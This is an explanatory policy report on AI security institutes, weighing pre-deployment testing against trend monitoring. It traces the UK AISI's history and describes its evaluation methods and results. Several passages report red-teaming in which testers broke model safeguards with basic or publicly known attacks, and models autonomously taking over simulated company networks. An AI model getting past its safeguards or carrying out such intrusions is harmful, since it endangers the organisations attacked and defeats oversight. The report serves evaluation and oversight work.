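# Model testing or trend monitoring: what AI security institutes should put first

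## What is the difference between testing a model and monitoring trends?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Many are called "AI safety institutes", but this report uses "AI security institute" for all of them. The UK opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan.

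An AI security institute has limited staff and has to choose whether they examine the next model a company is about to release or track where the field as a whole is going. Even a well-funded institute faces this choice. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, but both jobs need the same people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff the institute's "most critical asset" and point out that shifting away from testing before release would free some of their time.

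Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their range of uses makes them hard to study. A tester can find out how well a chess program plays chess, but a frontier model may draft a contract, write software and explain a laboratory procedure, and people keep finding new uses after release. AI's full potential "is still unclear", as MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

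AISI does not approve or ban models. At the start, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would not be a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Three years later the MPs asked for a separate regulator. Under their proposal, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide what risks the country should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The government has not committed to this. In late November 2026, responding to a different parliamentary committee, it did not commit even to giving AISI a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

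A test result or a trend line is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time.

### Measuring once and measuring over time

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four early subjects for evaluations: abilities that would help someone do harm, such as in computer crime or biology; effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs; the strength of a system's safeguards; and abilities that might lead people to lose control of the system, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it.

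The department also warned that testers may underestimate a system. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability with better instructions, better tools and more attempts, a process called elicitation. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model can't or that the testers haven't yet found how to get it to succeed.

Trend monitoring means repeatedly measuring the computing power, algorithms, capabilities, use and harms of AI as a whole.

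- Compute is the computing power that developers use to train a model, or that anyone uses to run one.
- Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute developers need to reach the same performance as their methods improve.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

Governments need to track algorithmic efficiency alongside compute, because compute alone would miss progress from better methods. To track use and harm, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) suggests counting a system's users, its revenue, and documented accidents and misuse.

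*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), written before any of the institutes existed, explains how a single test relates to a trend by separating measurement from monitoring. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. It starts with deciding what one needs to know, then checking whether a tool for finding it out already exists. Monitoring means using a measurement over time so that changes become visible.

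Whittlestone and Clark use face recognition as their example. Gender Shades, an audit published in 2018, showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred such systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits. They wanted governments to go further and produce results continuously, so that policymakers could see whether the systems on sale were getting better or worse.

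The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the same two definitions and adds the condition that the measurements must come "in a common format". It compares this to measuring inflation. Statisticians collect thousands of prices and reduce them to one estimate, which is meaningful because they do it in much the same way each time. One month's prices can't show inflation, however carefully they are collected. Similarly, testing two models on different sets of tasks doesn't show a trend, even if both tests are excellent.

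Monitoring, as Whittlestone and Clark use the term, includes testing individual products, as long as the testing is ongoing. It also includes comparing one trend with another. They suggest that a government might act to correct the balance if offensive uses of AI in computer security were growing much faster than defensive ones. Testing a single product would not reveal that difference in growth.

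Trend data describe the past, however long the series. Work on what is likely to come next is called foresight, which includes forecasts, scenarios and horizon scanning. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy. The UK Government Office for Science distinguishes it from extrapolating from past data. Its publication *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* describes scanners looking for "weak signals", which begin as background noise and may turn out to belong to a larger pattern. Most forecasting models, by contrast, project historical trends forward using a fixed view of how the system works. The office's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) cautions that these models become less reliable over the longer term, as the world changes.

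The difference matters in AI. Suppose a researcher publishes a cheap way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No existing data series would change that day, but someone whose job was to look for such developments might see at once that the method mattered.

### Five points of comparison

| | Testing a model | Monitoring trends |
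|---|---|---|
| What staff study | One model and its safeguards | The field: compute, methods, capabilities, use, harms |
| When | Mostly in the run-up to a release, sometimes after it | Continuously, over years |
| Access they need | The model itself, before the public has it | Largely public data and an ordinary customer's access; company figures help |
| Question they answer | What can this model do, and how well do its safeguards hold? | How fast is AI changing, and who is using it for what? |
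| Decision the answer serves | Whether to fix, delay or restrict a release, and whom to warn | Budgets, laws, international agreements, what to test next |

Testing a model depends on the companies for timing and access far more than monitoring trends does. A developer decides when a model is ready and when outsiders may see it, and testers have to work within that schedule. In the UK the arrangement is voluntary. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI receives models before deployment under agreements with the major developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

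Whittlestone and Clark deliberately asked for much less. They proposed that governments look at what was commercially available and seek no more information than a standard customer could expect to get. That makes monitoring easier to start and harder for a company to shut off, but it leaves gaps. A customer cannot see internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, and often cannot find out how a model was made. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, training compute and training data of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The institute wanted government to go beyond the customer's view by requiring standard disclosure of facts such as compute and asking leading laboratories to tell officials when they begin large training runs. Such monitoring would also need company cooperation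 or a law, but not access to the model itself.

### One imagined model

Suppose a company gives AISI access to a new model two weeks before release. With the safeguards off, the model breaks into a simulated company network in four out of ten attempts, which the company's previous model never managed. With the safeguards on, it refuses, until a tester finds, in an afternoon, a prompt that gets past them.

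A minister who hears this has about ten days to act. She can ask the company to repair the safeguard before releasing the model, but she cannot forbid the release. She can also have the government's cyber security staff warn hospitals and power companies to install overdue software fixes. She cannot learn from the test whether a rival will have the same ability by the spring, whether a free version will follow within a year, or how many public bodies already depend on systems that such a model could attack.

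Suppose the same minister now has three years of data on compute and use. The data show how much compute went into the largest training runs each year, how quickly the amount needed for a given level of performance fell, and which hospitals, banks and councils have adopted AI systems, and from which developers. She can use the first two to estimate when smaller developers will be able to afford an ability that only the richest company can afford today. If the estimate is eighteen months, that is a reason to pay for replacing old computer systems across the public sector in this year's budget, because the work takes longer than that. The estimate also bears on whether a new law should cover a handful of companies or a few hundred.

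She could not have learned from those three years of figures that this model breaks into networks. Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in hacking ability, depending on the data developers use and what they train each model to do in the final stage. From the figures alone, she would know that a model of this sort was due at about this time, but not that it was this one or that its safeguard failed within an afternoon. The test would let her deal with this release, but without the figures she would be just as unprepared for the next one.

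### A series of tests is trend data

Testing and monitoring overlap more in practice than in the table. A test is a measurement, so staff who repeat a test on one model after another are monitoring in Whittlestone and Clark's sense.

AISI's work on computer security involves both testing models and monitoring trends. Its researchers found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, as ITPro reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The researchers had to test individual models to get each data point, but they could find the doubling time only by comparing results over time.

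At the end of November, two AISI directors briefed the prime minister in writing (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). This is a judgement about a trend, although the institute is best known for testing. The directors based it partly on AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, which a test of a finished model would not detect.

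The decisions that accompanied the warning were also long-range, and none depended on whether a particular model came out that month. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, in addition to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

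Monitoring also informs testing. Whittlestone and Clark observe that governments can always gather experts to look into a problem, but that many of the problems worth gathering them for are visible only to someone who is already watching continuously. Testers can likewise use a rise in reports of one kind of fraud to decide what to try on the next model.

An institute that tests every important model gets some trend data from those tests, but the results form a series only if staff give successive models the same tasks, with similar effort at elicitation and the same standard of success. Otherwise, an apparent jump in ability may only show that the testers have improved. Models eventually complete every task, and the scores stop rising. Staff then have to write harder tasks and run them on the older models too, so that the new results can be compared with the old ones. This work doesn't help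 a minister who has ten days to make a decision, and it falls to the same engineers who are trying to finish testing the next model before its release.

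## Why did governments build their AI institutes around testing?

When Whittlestone and Clark proposed in August 2021 that governments measure and monitor AI, they had in mind mainly products already on sale and public research. They complained that the technology kept surprising governments. Officials had struggled with the face recognition company Clearview AI, faked videos and recommendation systems on platforms such as YouTube, all of which were already in wide use. Researchers had worked on the underlying methods for well over a decade, and much of their work was public. A government that had followed it could have considered the consequences earlier.

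Whittlestone and Clark proposed that government staff track deployed systems and the harm they cause, research, and the inputs developers use, such as data and compute. Some of this is simple counting. Computer vision, for instance, made up 31.7% of AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) in 2020. Whittlestone and Clark thought inputs might sometimes give earlier warning than products or benchmark scores. For language models, they based this on a 2020 finding by OpenAI researchers that the models improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them. A government that knew who was using large amounts of compute would therefore have some idea of who was about to release a highly capable system.

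They also warned that a government could set up a measurement body with no real connection to the officials who make decisions, so they advised starting with small pilots, each for a part of government with a definite problem. They wanted civil servants to set the objectives and keep hold of the data, even where universities or companies did some of the work. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new products would take policymakers by surprise, "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests.

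In 2021, the weakness of relying on public information was not obvious. Officials would have to estimate compute from published papers, but the leading developers still reported such figures. After OpenAI withheld them for GPT-4 in March 2023, officials could learn less about the newest models from public sources than they could two years earlier.

### The UK's central functions

In the same month the UK government published a White Paper, a formal statement of planned policy, on regulating AI. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority, would apply a common set of principles in their own fields. Central government would do the work that needed a view of the whole economy, and ministers divided this work into seven "central functions".

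Two of the seven were close to what Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. Horizon scanning staff would follow emerging trends in AI development, consult frontier researchers and pass on signs of new risks. Staff working on cross-sectoral risk assessment would keep a society-wide register of AI risks and look for any that fell between regulators. The register would cover low-probability, high-impact risks. Ministers' examples were existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and risks to biosecurity.

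Much of the monitoring in the White Paper, however, concerned the regulatory framework itself. The function that ministers placed "at the heart" of their approach was a check on whether the framework reduced risks and whether it hindered innovation. A civil servant could do this well and learn little about what the next generation of models would be able to do.

Officials came closer to tracking AI itself in a short case study on large language models. They observed that training compute is much easier to assess than data or talent, and suggested that a law might require developers to report models over a certain size. They also noted that compute figures would become a poorer guide to who had access to powerful models if open-source development spread. The government asked for public views on the idea but judged that specific regulation of such models would be premature.

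In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the first versions of the central functions were not due until more than a year after the White Paper. It thought this was too slow and wanted three small pilots to begin immediately.

- Officials would set up a national public record of harms and failures. An existing non-profit database collects such cases from news reports, and regulators could add incidents that they know of but have not made public.
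- They would regularly collect data on compute use and on the compute that developers expected to need, drawing on company accounts, import duties, export controls and what firms were willing to disclose.
- They would ask developers to tell them when a large training run was about to start.

The record of harms had support among the people it would affect. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, 96% of 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society agreed that the leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses to government. The Ada Lovelace Institute was more cautious about having developers notify government of training runs. It conceded that nobody yet knew how much time government would need to prepare for a new model, or what it could do with that time.

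The government did create part of what it had promised. By November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a Central AI Risk Function. In February 2024 ministers reported in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, their reply to the White Paper consultation, that they were recruiting a multidisciplinary team for cross-sector risk assessment and monitoring. A letter from the UK government (2024) that month described this work as established and cited Whittlestone's praise for the balance the UK had struck between innovation and risk. So by the time the UK had a testing institute, it also had a small unit in a policy department with a monitoring brief.

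### The companies offer access

In June 2023 the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The offer gave officials something they could not get from public data, and it did not require a law.

Within days, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the government could not see advances in AI coming, and that early access to finished models might not be enough to give it thorough or long-range foresight. They proposed that the leading developers also send officials several versions of a "training run report", the first before training began and the last after release. Each would cover the compute used, the number and type of chips, their location, and the results of the company's own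 evaluations.

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted a report at least a month before training and another at least a month before release. If training takes three months and the developer then spends a month preparing the model for release, the early report gives officials five months' notice that a model of a certain size is coming. Access shortly before release gives them a few weeks. The early report can't describe abilities the model doesn't have yet, so neither kind of information replaces the other. They added that companies could already run evaluations that the government lacked the expertise to repeat, and that some facts about a model can't be learned by using it.

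Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme was cheap, as they thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run it. It was also voluntary, so the absence of legislation does not explain why ministers put testing first. They did see a risk that companies would avoid looking for dangerous abilities if they had to report them, and suggested promising companies limits on how officials could use the information.

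Concern about AI was growing at the same time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank where Whittlestone now worked, replied to the White Paper a few months after its publication. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) lists heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

Ministers already had a team that could take up the companies' offer. In the White Paper they had described a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up British capability in these models and help the country benefit from them. By the autumn it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a research team working on safety and evaluations. When the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, the institute took the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the original work of strengthening the UK's capabilities and finding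 public-sector uses for AI (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

### The Bletchley agreement

Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, governments including the US, the EU and Japan made a non-binding agreement with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. China attended the summit and signed its general declaration but did not join the testing agreement.

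The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew two commitments from the summit. Companies and governments would share responsibility for safety, with companies doing their own testing and governments checking from outside. Governments would also share test results with other countries where a model would be available, as far as they securely could.

Countries at the summit also commissioned some trend work, a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair the writing group, and the new institute would provide its secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research without producing new material, so its quality would be limited by the measurements other people had made.

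### What the founding paper promised

The department published the institute's founding paper during the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that the release of ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment", because progress had come faster than people expected. The institute's mission was therefore to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

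That is a foresight aim, and a government could pursue it in several ways. It could hire forecasters, or statisticians to build the series that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. The department gave the new institute three functions:

1. to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems;
2. to carry out basic research on AI safety;
3. to help information move between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

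For some of its four evaluation subjects, the department planned to do more than test models before release. Staff would study effects on society partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people used a system. On loss of control, they might track how well AI systems could help build more powerful ones, since that could lead to rapid advances. The department said safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing the systems then available.

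Most of what the monitoring proposals had asked for appears under the third function, as things the institute could do. It could collate data on deployment and use. It could also support one process for academics and the public to report harms, and another for companies to disclose information about their systems to public safety bodies. The wording on evaluations is firmer, describing them as something the institute "will develop and run".

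The department expected evaluations, as they improved, to give early warning of some of the worst risks. Whittlestone and Clark had also promised early warning, but from data on compute and research, which officials can collect before or during a model's training. An evaluation can detect an ability only after somebody has built a model that has it. The warning comes before the public has the model, but the developer may have had it for months.

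The department also admitted that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" for safe development, because they might have basic limits as a way of assessing risk and because good governance needs more than risk assessment. It proposed research to fill the gap, including tools for checking whether companies follow the rules, better methods of evaluation and new ways to make systems safer. It did not propose a team to measure trends. This is a little surprising because Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, had for years co-written the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of developments in the field, and had helped to compile an index of who owned large clusters of AI chips.

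### The case for a laboratory in government

The department argued mainly that governments needed evaluations they could trust. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of them the companies that built those systems, and they had no common standard of quality. Governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. An institute that ran its own tests would be free of commercial pressure and could check the companies' claims.

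The other reason was national security. To judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, testers have to know which steps are hard and which facts are missing from public sources, and states keep that knowledge secret. The department concluded that only governments could run such evaluations.

The national security argument is the stronger of the two reasons to prefer testing to monitoring. If government doesn't do national security testing, no university or charity can do it instead, but trend monitoring already had other providers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2023 survey described seven, including the AI Index at Stanford University and Epoch, a research group with a database of more than 500 AI models. The department said that its own institute would concentrate on research that others could not or would not do, so an official could reasonably leave trend monitoring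 to Stanford and Epoch.

The argument about verification is less decisive, because it applies to trend data as well. Epoch estimated compute from whatever companies chose to publish, and outsiders couldn't check a company's training compute any more than its test results. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that government had powers the existing monitors lacked. Government could require developers to disclose these figures, ask cloud computing providers for them, and receive commercial secrets in confidence. By 2023, only government could obtain reliable compute data, just as only government could run weapons tests, which is a reason for government to do both.

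Circumstances probably mattered as much as argument. The companies had offered access to models, the taskforce had already hired researchers who knew how to test them, and the department had just set up a separate unit for risks across the economy. The founding paper describes the institute as supplying that unit with up-to-date information from the frontier. Seen this way, ministers assigned monitoring to policy officials rather than rejecting it, and gave most of the new technical staff to testing. A later section covers whether monitoring then got the people and money it needed.

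### The American institute

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran the face recognition evaluations that Whittlestone and Clark had admired, so testing was a natural speciality. The US also went further than the UK on monitoring. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This was close to the notice of training runs that the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted, and it was legally binding. But the requirement rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department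 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### From safety to security

When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. AISI's recruitment notice *AI Risk Analysis Lead* has the same emphasis, listing chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, crimes such as fraud, and loss of control. The job was in a Risk Assessment Team whose objectives included "situational awareness on emerging AI risks", so the institute had by then taken on some monitoring of new risks.

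Three months later, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can help people do harm as well as good), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None is about bias or discrimination, which the department had included among the subjects for evaluation in 2023. The institute also described its original purpose differently, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That is still the mission of the institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, and it does not mention surprise.

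Testing still took up most of the agenda. For cyber misuse alone, the AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations, and it used teams of human experts to find the upper limit of what a model could do. Other teams worked on solutions, such as stronger safeguards and structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institute's researchers had also started to study how businesses, organisations and individuals were using AI, which it called societal resilience work. They planned to combine data on use with interviews and field observation, and to model risks such as over-reliance on AI and its spread through critical infrastructure. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended tracking AI use and its effects, and the AI Security Institute described this as a new activity for 2025.

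The team responsible for the science of evaluations wanted to predict what new models could do before anyone tested them, by combining facts about each model with past evaluation results. Those results were often sparse because long tasks are expensive to run, so the team was trying a statistical method that estimates missing results from patterns across many tasks and models. The method needs many comparable test results, and by 2025 the institute had spent eighteen months producing tests.

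## How does a pre-deployment test work, and what have such tests found?

By early 2024, a few months after the Bletchley summit, AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. It had to hire most of its testers first. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and by the following May the institute had more than 30. The first results AISI published, from April 2024, covered models that were already public, and testers got past those models' safeguards with basic methods.

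AISI described how it works in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) and then, after about a year of testing, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

### Choosing the model and agreeing access

AISI can't test every model that companies release, so staff estimate which ones are most likely to have harmful abilities. In 2024 they relied mainly on how much compute the developer had used and how easily people could get the model. They concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and admitted that this might miss other risky models. This selection depends on trend data, because compute is a useful guide only if more of it has usually produced more capable models.

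Next, the institute and the developer agree on what testers may use. AISI asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If testers had only the public version and it refused to explain how to make a toxin, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguard had worked. AISI also wants to switch off the developer's filters, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly to the engineers who know the model best.

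To protect developers' secrets, AISI gives each developer and each test a code name and limits which staff can see the details. In return, it wants developers to promise not to log what testers type, since a developer that had the test questions could train its next model on them.

Testers usually have access to the model for only a short time, so they write and review the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report's structure beforehand. This also makes it harder for them to choose a flattering or alarming way to present the results afterwards.

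### From question sets to human trials

AISI begins with question sets because software can collect and mark many answers in a few days. In one early exercise, staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend a career, changing facts such as the parents' occupations. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. AISI no longer works on bias, but its staff can use the same design for other subjects.

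Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark. For open-ended questions, staff usually have another language model mark the answers against an expert-written list of required points, and they compare its marks with those of human experts.

Testers also have to keep their questions out of the models' training data, because a model that has seen a question before may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. For this reason, Scale AI kept the data private for a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it released in October 2026. It made the benchmark with CAISI, which had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. About 30 models averaged roughly 50% and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models answered most of the questions that they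 themselves had identified as potentially dangerous.

AISI does not draw strong conclusions from question sets alone, because a model may be able to describe a task without being able to do it. Agent tasks test whether the model can do it. Staff connect the model to software that can run commands on an isolated virtual computer. The software sends the model a description of the task and the tools. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and sends back the output, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a set limit. Most agent tasks in computer security are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Software can mark the result by checking whether the string is correct.

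Testers may report the share of attempts that succeed, or count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving the task by the ten-attempt measure. That measure is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the success rate per attempt is a better guide when one failure would set off an alarm.

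Red-teaming means having experts try to misuse a model or get past its safeguards. Some follow a set scenario, such as planning a particular crime, and others start from a broad goal and see how much the model can help them achieve it. In work for the Bletchley summit, AISI and the company Faculty AI found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated attacks took only a couple of hours. Red-teaming gives a detailed picture of a few areas, but experts usually try each scenario only once.

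The slowest method is a human uplift study, which measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Researchers need a harmless task that is close enough to the dangerous one to be informative. AISI uses these studies to learn what level of model ability should cause concern, so that staff can watch for it with cheaper automated tests.

The early evidence on uplift was weak. AISI and the security company Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and had experts score models on them. They concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of those tasks, but this was expert judgement, because nobody measured how novices performed without a model. Other early projects found that models and web search often gave people similar information. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem in a way that search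 could not, but they were wrong so often that they might also make a novice perform worse.

These tests have to fit the time available. AISI planned to run automated tests on every model, which takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results suggested a notable jump in ability, staff would add manual work for another week or two. Only the most worrying cases would get full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which takes several more weeks, so a test that went through every stage would last a month or longer. The plan also depends on the automated tests not missing anything, because a model that wrongly passes them gets no further testing. AISI said it was an open scientific question whether automated tests could be relied on in this way.

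Staff then compare the scores with baselines, which are the results of human experts, novices or other leading models on the same tasks. A dangerous-looking score matters less if a model that has been public for months already achieves it. Finally, staff report their findings to the developer.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1

At the end of 2024, UK AISI and US AISI, the predecessor of CAISI, published the results of two joint tests. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the models used for comparison.

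| Test (who ran it) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

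Neither model looked like a large step beyond what was already available. The clearest exception was o1's performance on the 40 public cyber challenges, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. The institutes estimated standard errors of 8 percentage points for o1's score and 7.6 for the best comparison model's, so the totals alone don't establish which was better. The fact that o1 solved the same challenges and more is stronger evidence, but three extra challenges of one type are still weak evidence of a general advantage.

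Each public challenge also had a human benchmark, the time the first team took to solve it in a competition. None of the five models solved a challenge with a benchmark above 75 minutes, according to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

In biology, the US testers found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once testers gave it specialist software. AISI did not publish its own biology results. Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards. The US testers succeeded in most cases with publicly known attacks, and AISI said the safeguards could be "routinely" circumvented. The published o1 test did not cover safeguards.

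The two tests also show how unstable such scores can be. AISI used a set of 47 cyber challenges both times and described it in the same terms. Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges in the first test and 46% in the second, where it served as a comparison model for o1. That difference is as large as the gap between Sonnet and o1, and the summary of the o1 test does not explain it. A better set-up, a change in scoring or luck could each account for it. The institutes warned against using their figures to rank models, and this difference is a good reason to take the warning seriously. The international network of such institutes completed its first shared guidance on good practice only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

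### Simulated networks in 2026

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker must link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

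Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the simulated network attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published days later. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. It did not complete a second simulated network, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems and the test hadn't really reached the industrial part.

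In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence that the newer version had improved. If both versions had the same success rate, near one half, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed the industrial network, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

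Both networks lacked active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once given network access, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

It then built a harder network, "Zero Energy", with help from the US security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff planted no route for an attacker to find and added many of the protections a careful company would have. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised new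 techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said the models beat Zero Energy the first time staff tried them, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Help Net Security also reports that testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection did not work in the simulation. It adds that a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence of progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, since all of them faced the same network, but much weaker evidence about how a real bank or hospital would fare.

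### What changed as a result

AISI sees itself partly as a partner that helps developers strengthen their safeguards. In both 2024 tests, the institutes gave the developer their findings before release. Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards, but the published summary of that test, which came out four weeks after the model, does not mention any fix.

OpenAI and Anthropic described clearer cases in September 2025. OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that an attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and said some of these reports led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said government testers had found a general way around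 one of its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the system instead of only blocking that attack.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which cases to publish, but the accounts are still good evidence that testing can lead to repairs. Much of the work took place over months and through several versions of the safeguards, including on products already in use, so the accounts don't show that a couple of weeks of access before a release would achieve as much.

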